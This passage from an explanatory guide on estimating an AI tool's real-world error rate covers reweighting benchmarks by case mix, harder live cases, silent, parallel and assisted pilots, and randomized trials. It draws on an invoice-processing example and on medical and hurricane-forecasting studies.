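|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 40% | 0.2 points |
| Scanned | 8 of 100 | 8% | 50% | 4 points |
| Handwritten | not tested | 0% to 100% | 10% | 0 to 10 points |
| All | 10 of 500 | 2% on the benchmark | 100% | 4.2 to 14.2 points |

The live rate would be between 4.2% and 14.2%, or 1,680 to 5,680 errors a month. The benchmark rate of 2% is below that range because four-fifths of the benchmark invoices were the kind the tool handles best.

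Sampling error widens the range. The Wilson intervals are 0.1% to 1.8% for electronic invoices and 4.1% to 15.0% for scanned ones. To combine them, the director multiplies each interval by its live share, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the estimates to the lower ends, and does the same for the upper ends. This gives a range of 2.2% to 7.7% for the two tested kinds together. Including the untested handwritten invoices widens it to 2.2% to 17.7%. Nearly all the sampling error comes from the scanned invoices, because the vendor tested so few of them. Testing about 85 electronic invoices and 415 scanned ones would have nearly halved the sampling error for the same amount of work.

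The easiest way to improve the estimate is to test some handwritten invoices. If the tool got 10 out of 50 wrong, the interval for its error rate on handwriting would be 11% to 33%, so handwritten invoices would add between 1.1 and 3.3 points to the overall rate instead of between 0 and 10. The director could also assume that handwriting is at least as hard to read as scanned print, which would raise the lower limit from 4.2% to 5%, but she would have no data to support that assumption. Alternatively, she could send every handwritten invoice to a clerk. The tool would then handle the other 90% and err on 4.2 / 0.9 = 4.7% of them.

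She can estimate the live shares by sorting a random sample of recent invoices. The shares don't have to be exact, since overstating the scanned share by three points and understating the electronic share by the same amount changes the estimated error rate by only about 0.2 points. She should also treat good and bad invoices as separate kinds, because bad ones are much more common in the benchmark than in live work.

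### The jagged-intelligence model

AI systems are often "jagged", meaning that they do very well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models how this affects a buyer who relies on a benchmark. In the model, the average loss from errors in live use (the deployment loss) is higher than on the benchmark if and only if an organisation relies most heavily on the tasks the system is worst at.

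If every error costs the same, the condition follows from the weighted sum. Call a kind's live share divided by its benchmark share its usage ratio. Then, for the kinds the benchmark contains:

- live error rate − benchmark error rate = covariance of usage ratio and error rate across benchmark cases

The covariance is positive when the kinds with high usage ratios tend to have high error rates. Excluding handwritten invoices, 44% of the company's invoices are electronic and 56% are scanned, compared with 80% and 20% of the benchmark. The usage ratios are therefore about 0.56 and 2.8. The tool has a higher error rate on scanned invoices, which have the higher ratio, so its live rate of 4.7% is 2.7 points above its benchmark rate.

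"Most heavily" must mean relative to the benchmark. If 60% of the company's invoices were electronic and 40% scanned, the tool would handle the most common kind best. The live error rate would be 3.5%, still higher than the benchmark rate, because the benchmark had an even larger share of electronic invoices.

The model also helps identify which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the errors on scanned invoices would cut the benchmark rate by 0.8 points, from 2% to 1.2%, but would cut the tested kinds' contribution to the live rate by 2 points, from 4.2 to 2.2. A vendor trying to improve its benchmark score would therefore undervalue that work. Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category so that buyers can reweight it to match their own mix of tasks.

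An earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), explains where the weak spots might come from. In its model, tasks lie along a line, and neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The system knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by linear interpolation between the nearest known points on either side. At distances *s* and *t* from those two points, its expected squared error is *st*/(*s* + *t*), which is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two.

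Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is called the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of known points shortens all the gaps but leaves their relative lengths the same. Gans uses this to explain why systems with much better scores still fail in surprising places.

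The paradox misleads only buyers whose benchmark gives short and long gaps equal weight. A random sample of live tasks would fall into the long gaps as often as users do, so its error rate would be close to the live rate. The model shows how a benchmark can understate the live error rate, but not how much real benchmarks understate it.

### When cases of the same kind are harder

Reweighting assumes that the tool's error rate on each kind of invoice is the same in live use as on the benchmark. The vendor's scanned invoices may have come from an office scanner, while the company's include photographs taken on building sites. If the tool gets 12% of the company's scanned invoices wrong rather than 8%, the tested kinds contribute 6.2 points instead of 4.2. No choice of weights would reveal this, because both sets of invoices count as "scanned".

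Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found a large change of this sort when they retested image-recognition systems built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected pictures from Flickr, the source of the original pictures, that had been uploaded at around the same time. They paid online workers to pick out those that showed each class, and chose ten per class. The mix of classes matched the original, so reweighting by class would have predicted no change, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The error rate of the model that had scored best on the original test rose from 17.1% to 27.8%.

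Recht and colleagues traced much of the fall in accuracy to which pictures they had chosen within each class. They recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool.

| Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
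|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original's | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A vendor who drops every invoice that two accountants disagree about is probably doing something similar, since those invoices are likely to be the hard ones. The director should ask how many invoices the vendor dropped and why.

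*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained much of the fall. The selection frequencies came from only about ten workers per picture, so some pictures got high frequencies by luck, and the new set was harder than its measured frequencies implied. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. That makes the retest weaker evidence of a hidden fault in the models, but it doesn't help someone who relied on the original score, because the models still made more errors on the new pictures.

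Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so more accurate models lost less. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test for years, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a penalty from tuning that was the same for every model.

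The ranking of the models barely changed. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls such a benchmark "a bad thermometer and a good compass", since it can identify the better system without giving its true accuracy. But he warns that the ranking can also fail, for example if some developers train for the test more than others. A director can therefore rely on a benchmark more for choosing between two vendors than for estimating a monthly error count, provided that neither vendor has trained specially for the test.

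Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how this could happen. Each system has a skill *s*, and case difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, which leads to:

- accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Harder cases raise *μ*, which lowers every system's accuracy but keeps the systems in the same order. The director can use this to see how much difficulty might affect error rates. If harder live invoices lower the number inside Φ by 0.5, an error rate of 2% rises to about 6%, and a rival's 4% rises to about 11%. A small drop in accuracy can therefore multiply a low error rate. In the same study, the best model on a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, lost 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from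 1.6% to 4.5%.

### Five causes of a gap

The director can test for each likely cause of a gap before launch:

| Cause | Invoice example | Check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | More scanned invoices than in the benchmark | Sort a sample of recent invoices by kind and reweight |
| Messier inputs | Creased paper, or three attachments in one email | Run the same invoices twice, first cleaned up and then as they arrived |
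| Missing context | A purchase order that someone files a week late | Replay old invoices with only the records that existed on the day |
| Changed integration or settings | A new threshold, or a scanner program that loses decimal points | Put the benchmark through the company's own set-up and compare each decision with the vendor's |
| Change over time | New suppliers or tax rules | Test invoices from after the vendor finished the tool, month by month |

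She should change one thing at a time, using the same invoices where possible. If she switches to raw scans, removes late purchase orders and lowers the threshold all at once, she will see a higher error rate without knowing which change to reverse. She also needs a final run with all the live conditions together, because a missing purchase order may do no harm when the scan is clear but cause errors when it is smudged. These checks don't show how clerks will respond to the tool, so she needs a pilot to find that out.

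### Emergency-department records

Performance can hold up when a system moves from tidy test cases to real records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on records from 79 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The records were unstructured text, with the usual gaps and clutter of hospital notes. The model was tested at three points in each case, with only the information available at that point. Two experienced doctors also suggested diagnoses for every case. Two other doctors rated all the suggestions without being told the source, and for more than 80% of them said they couldn't tell whether a person or the model had made the suggestion.

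The table gives the share of cases in which nothing on the list of suggestions was exactly right or very close.

| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 34.2% | 45.6% | 51.9% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 30.4% | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 20.3% | 24.1% | 31.6% |

*Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different figures. Across its 76 cases, the model was right or nearly right at triage 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, as concluding that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

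The model kept its lead over the doctors, but its error rate depended heavily on how much information it had. An earlier version, o1-preview, failed to give a correct or very close diagnosis in 11.4% of 70 published teaching cases. A hospital that expected the same error rate at triage would have underestimated it by a factor of three. The triage rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 76 cases, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 44%.

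Brodeur and colleagues also looked for contamination by comparing the model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, which is not a significant difference. But those percentages imply that only 34 cases came after the cutoff, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The emergency study covered one hospital and tested text only, and no one treated a patient on the model's advice. It measured diagnosis, but emergency doctors also spend much of their time deciding who needs attention first and whom to admit. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used notes from 10,000 emergency visits to test earlier models on decisions about admission, scans and antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 8% lower than a junior doctor's, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 24%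 lower. The newer model may also be better at those decisions, but we can't tell from a study of diagnosis.

### Hurricane forecasts in live use

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has now been tested on past storms and through most of two live seasons. Its track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, not a share of cases. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, settled the design using storms from 2022, then tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each test year, they retrained it only on data from earlier years. They also scored forecasts that had started six hours earlier, because a new forecast takes about six and a half hours to arrive, too late for forecasters to use. Five days ahead, the model's average track error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional global system.

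DeepMind's model has run live since June 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the US National Hurricane Center and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* on the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's Atlantic track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two storms because the model's forecasts were not yet available.

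The lead was larger in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones. Its forecasts also shifted more from one run to the next, as they did before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, and sudden changes make it harder to decide whether to evacuate. The DeepMind paper's co-authors include James Franklin, who supplied the 2026 figures, and two of the 2025 review's authors. But anyone can check a storm's recorded position, so there is less room for bias than when people judge a diagnosis.

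The historical test was probably a good guide because it used whole recent seasons and gave the model no more time than it would have in live use. Some live conditions still differed. Alet and colleagues report that their historical tests took each storm's starting position from records that experts had cleaned up afterwards, while the live system has to use real-time observations. In September 2025 they also replaced the software that turns the neural network's output into a storm's position, strength and size. This improved forecasts of strength noticeably and those of size greatly, but a test of the network alone would have missed the improvement because the network stayed the same.

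The hurricane center also has a way to tell whether a forecaster has got worse or the storms have got harder. It compares each forecast with a simple one based only on past storms and the current storm's motion:

- skill = 100% × (error of simple forecast − error of forecast) / error of simple forecast

The director could use a basic rule, such as holding every invoice whose total differs from its purchase order, in the same way. If the rule makes errors more often on the company's scanned invoices than on the vendor's, the company's invoices are probably harder, and she should expect the tool's error rate to rise too.

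Good live results for one output do not guarantee good results for another. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' own AI model predicted storm tracks better than the centre's conventional model but showed "no skill whatsoever" on strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. The centre introduced a correction in August 2026. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error in predicted strength to about a third, but Local 10 cautions that it does not yet apply to the sets of forecasts that professional forecasters rely on most.

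## Running a live pilot

A pilot tests the tool on live invoices before the company commits to using it. The four common designs measure different error rates, so a vendor who quotes a pilot result should also name the design.

| Design | What happens | Error rate it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent pilot | The tool processes live invoices but nobody sees its decisions | The tool alone | Checking a sample of decisions | Nobody reacts to the tool |
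| Parallel running | The tool and the clerks decide the same invoices separately | The tool alone and the clerks alone | Settling disagreements | Shared mistakes look like agreement |
| Assisted pilot | Clerks see the tool's decisions and may act on them | Clerk plus tool | Training, and mistakes that reach suppliers | People report only the errors they notice |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which clerks get the tool | The final outcome, with and without the tool | Thousands of cases | A real effect may be too small to detect |

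### Silent pilots

In a silent pilot, the system runs on live cases as it would after launch, but its outputs stay hidden. *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI in pathology laboratories, recommends not updating the system during the pilot. A silent pilot can also show whether the data the system needs are available and whether its outputs arrive early enough to be useful.

Suppose the tool runs silently on one month's 40,000 invoices. The accountants then check a random 1,000 and find 40 wrong decisions. The error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, so the vendor's 2% was too low for this company. At ten minutes an invoice, the check takes about 167 hours. It gives only a poor estimate of how often the tool misses bad invoices, because the sample contains only about 10 of them.

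Silent pilots sometimes reveal much bigger problems. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen baby with a blockage a higher score than a randomly chosen baby without one. It was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than tossing a coin. The babies' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. They needed new data because they had used the first silent dataset to fix the model.

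The same applies to a buyer who uses a silent pilot to choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports that a British hospital group first ran its X-ray software silently, then used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents. That is sensible, but if the director picks the threshold that gave the fewest errors in March, she should measure the tool's error rate in April.

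A silent pilot can't show how people respond to the tool, and people's actions can still distort the records used to grade it. Suppose the tool silently marks an invoice to be held because the total is wrong. A clerk spots the same mistake and gets a corrected version from the supplier. The payment record now shows a correct invoice, so the tool's hold looks like an error. Hospitals have the same problem when a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor who never saw the prediction treats the patient in time. The accountants should therefore judge each invoice as it looked when the tool received it.

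Silent trials have become fairly common in medicine. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. But Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes the same review and reports huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that its product "passed a silent trial".

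### Parallel running

Parallel running adds a comparison with the existing staff. The clerks decide every invoice as usual, and the director compares their decisions with the tool's. Suppose the true position for 1,000 invoices is as follows:

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 940 | 20 |
| Tool wrong | 30 | 10 |

The tool is wrong on 40 invoices (4%) and the clerks on 30 (3%), but the director doesn't know this, and the two easy ways to estimate the error rates both give wrong answers. If she treats the clerks' decisions as the answer key, every disagreement counts as a tool error, and the tool's error rate appears to be 5%. If the accountants check only the 50 disagreements, they find 30 tool errors (3%) and 20 clerk errors (2%). Both rates are one percentage point too low because nobody checks the 10 invoices on which the tool and the clerks made the same mistake.

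However, the difference between those two rates, one percentage point, is correct, because mistakes shared by the tool and the clerks cancel out, as they do when comparing two tools. The accountants can therefore find out whether the tool or the clerks make more errors by checking only the 50 disagreements, which takes a twentieth of the work of checking everything. To estimate either error rate, they must also check some invoices on which the tool and the clerks agreed.

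The clerks cost nothing extra, since they would be processing the invoices anyway. But clerks who know that a machine may replace them will probably be more careful than usual during the pilot. It would be fairer to compare the machine with clerks working as they normally do, including when they are tired in December.

### Assisted pilots

In an assisted pilot, the clerks see the tool's decisions and can overrule them. The result depends on the tool's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that clerks correct, and the share *h* of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn:

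- error rate of clerk plus tool = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

If the tool errs on 4% of invoices, and the clerks correct 60% of its errors and overturn 1% of its correct decisions, the combined error rate is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 2.6%. That is lower than the error rate of either the tool or the clerks alone. But if the clerks have grown used to the tool after three months and correct only 20% of its errors, the combined rate rises to 4.2%, slightly worse than the tool alone. A two-week pilot would probably end before this increase appeared.

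Many pilots count only the errors that users report, so a system can appear to improve while more of its errors go unnoticed. Suppose clerks check invoices processed by an AI tool that makes errors on 4% of them. In the first weeks, the clerks notice 60% of the errors and report 2.4% of invoices. Three months later, they notice only 20% and report 0.8%. The vendor's chart shows that errors fell by two-thirds, but the share of invoices with an unnoticed error has doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

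People using a system can also make far more errors than the system makes on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

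| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group. The error rate for identifying medical conditions was about 5% for the models alone and more than 65% for people using them. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons: people often didn't know what information the model needed, slight differences in wording led to very different answers, and the models mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

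The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study is still a good reason to test with real users, since neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted the failures. The director's clerks know far more about invoices than the public knows about medicine, so the gap may be smaller for them, but she has to measure it.

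### Two groups of doctors in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), an NBER working paper, reports a study that combined an assisted pilot with parallel running at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. An on-site physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice could not harm anyone. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

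After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a needed drug, but they included more tests that the physicians thought unhelpful.

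Three academic doctors, who never met the patients, reviewed the written records of 59 of them, with two doctors reading each record. They were much more impressed. In their view, the model's advice cut the share of plans with an error from 63% to about 48%. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians saw a fall from 93% to about 90%, again within chance. (The physicians' rates are so high partly because Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose original plans the physicians rated as harmful, or whose ratings had changed a lot.)

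The two groups differed mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the extra treatment wouldn't work. Laboratory tests can't settle this, because they covered only malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. For those conditions, the model's advice didn't help much. It led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, with one positive result from each.

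Reviewers who judged a pilot only from its written records would have concluded that the model worked well. The director runs the same risk if her accountants see only what the clerk typed, because a tool that helps clerks write better explanations may seem to help them make better decisions.

The study also shows how few errors people report. Health workers reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, possibly because reporting one meant writing an explanation. Yet 47% of the model's recommendations would not have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. This suggests that 0.5% is far too low, although 47% isn't an error rate either, because physicians can be wrong and some of those recommendations were neutral. The health workers weren't good at filtering the advice. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with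 53% of all recommendations.

### A Kenyan system from audit to pilot

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check what an officer writes in a patient's record. Several studies have followed the tool since its launch in February 2024, when it gave advice only on request.

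*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from that early version and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice actively harmful in 7.8% of cases. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice, so luck can't explain the difference. Either the advice changed between the two reviews or, more likely, the reviewers had different standards.

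In January 2025, Penda released a version that checks every visit automatically. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns, and red for serious ones, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool.

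In March and April, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The study's other numbers imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

This was a much stronger design than a before-and-after comparison, but the physicians didn't agree well about what was an error, with a kappa of only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. They also saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end the typical note was 600 characters long for officers using it, compared with 490 for the others. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the unusually high error rates without the tool and a non-standard way of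 measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

The system also changed during the rollout. In February, Penda was still rewriting the model's instructions, and it found a problem that earlier testing had not revealed: responses became slow when many officers used the tool at once. Korom and colleagues reported February's results separately, and the reductions were only 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, neither distinguishable from zero. From March, Penda also coached the officers who had the tool and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 16% and 13% reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of AI Consult and the coaching. A clinic that only turns on the software might get results closer to February's.

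AI Consult also ran for the officers without access to the tool, but hid its alerts from them. About 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and that share stayed flat while the other group's fell to 20%. Without that comparison, a change in the patients could have explained the fall.

Hiding the alerts also raised an ethical problem. One young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. The reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. (An infant also died in the group with the tool, at a time when officers could not reliably see red alerts.) Anyone planning a silent pilot where lives are at stake should decide beforehand whether somebody will monitor the hidden alerts and when that person may intervene.

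OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and helped analyse it. Patients reported no clear difference. When called eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but about 60% of patients didn't answer.

### The randomized trial in Kenya

A few days after that rollout ended, a different team began a trial of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics, with money from the Gates Foundation. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed data from 9,347 of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026).

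This time the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and two physicians independently judged each reported problem. The count therefore didn't depend on a clinical officer noticing a mistake.

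Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, so the raw odds ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560) = 1.08, slightly worse with AI. But after adjusting for clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues got an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

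The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, 90 were in the AI group and 585 in the control group. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
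| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic compares patients with others at the same clinic. The trial also adjusted for individual officers, so one busy officer with many failures would have raised the raw rate more than the adjusted rate.

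The trial's estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, favouring AI at 14 of the 16. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The adjusted comparison is probably fairer, but it is still too uncertain to establish a benefit. Assigning half the officers at each clinic to the tool, as Penda did in its own rollout, would have made the groups more alike from the start.

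### What the trial could not detect

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 95% confidence level, each group needs about:

- cases per group = 7.84 × design effect × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With the trial's assumed design effect of 1.5, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% takes about 7,000 patients, within its target of 9,000. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the rate would drop only to 1.74%, and detecting that would take almost 130,000 patients. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of those errors must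 have done no harm that showed up within two weeks.

The trial was even less able to detect rare harms. There were 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths across both groups, and the expert panel attributed none to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They describe the tool as safe, but warn that finding no difference does not prove the groups were equally safe.

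Some control officers may also have used AI Consult in the earlier rollout, which had ended just days before. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it warned them. If those habits lasted, the control group made fewer mistakes than officers who had never used the tool would have, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on this result. But the reviewers rated written records, as the academic doctors in Nigeria had, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes.

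The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts. It rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate, a total of 42 (4.2%). This is an error rate per red alert, not per patient. It covers false positives and bad advice but not false negatives, the visits in which AI Consult should have raised a red alert but didn't. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought their choice to follow or ignore it was justified only 28.4% of the time, so it would be unwise to rely on officers to catch the unsafe or inappropriate outputs.

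Few AI products reach a live pilot. According to HealthDay (2026), only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorized in the US had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found that 70 of 86 published trials reported a positive main result. Many of those tested image analysis, a narrower task than a whole consultation, and trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published.

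A randomized trial is probably too expensive for the finance director. If 0.2% of invoices currently end in a wrong payment, detecting a fall to 0.1% would take about 70,000 invoices at the same design effect, or nearly two months' work for the whole department. Someone would also have to check whether each payment was correct. She would learn more per hour of checking from a silent pilot followed by an assisted one, provided some clerks keep working without the tool for comparison.

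### Sites, users and cases that pilots leave out

Pilots usually start where they are most likely to go well. The head office has good scanners, and the clerks who volunteer tend to like new software. If the director tests the tool only there, she measures the error rate of her best clerks on her cleanest invoices. She should pick offices at random or, if she can test only two, include the one she worries about most.

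It can be hard to tell which way a choice of site biases the result. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback had already raised its standards, leaving AI Consult less room to help. But in UCSF's view, error rates in the same network were unusually high, which would have given the tool more room to help. Another chain of clinics can't adjust for this bias without knowing its own error rate.

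Exclusions can be just as important. In Penda's 2025 rollout, 40% of visits were ineligible, including dental and telemedicine visits. The 2026 trial screened 17,626 patients and analysed 53% of that number. It left out anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, so its results don't apply to the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous. There were good reasons for most of these exclusions, but the director should be suspicious if a vendor asks to exclude invoices after seeing the tool's decisions.

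### Setting acceptance criteria

As with the benchmark, before the pilot starts the director should decide what result the tool needs. A good rule is that the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate must be below 5%. A measured rate below 5% isn't enough, because a tool with a true rate of 6% could easily score 4.8% on a small sample.

The number of invoices checked then determines how likely a good tool is to pass. This table assumes that the invoices are independent.

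| Invoices checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% | At a true rate of 4% | At a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 57% | 15% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 88% | 29% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 80 | over 99% | 53% | 2% |

A tool whose true error rate equals the limit has only a 2% chance of passing, however many invoices the accountants check. But with 500 invoices, a tool with a true error rate of 3% fails almost half the time. The 4% tool from the silent pilot made 40 errors in 1,000 invoices, so it would have failed. Even with 2,000 invoices, its chance of passing would have been little better than even. If the director would accept a 4% tool, she needs either a higher limit or a much larger sample.

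She needs a separate limit for misses. About 400 bad invoices arrive each month, and if the tool misses at most 11 of them, the upper end of the interval for its miss rate is below 5%. The count includes only the bad invoices that somebody identifies, so the true miss rate could be higher.

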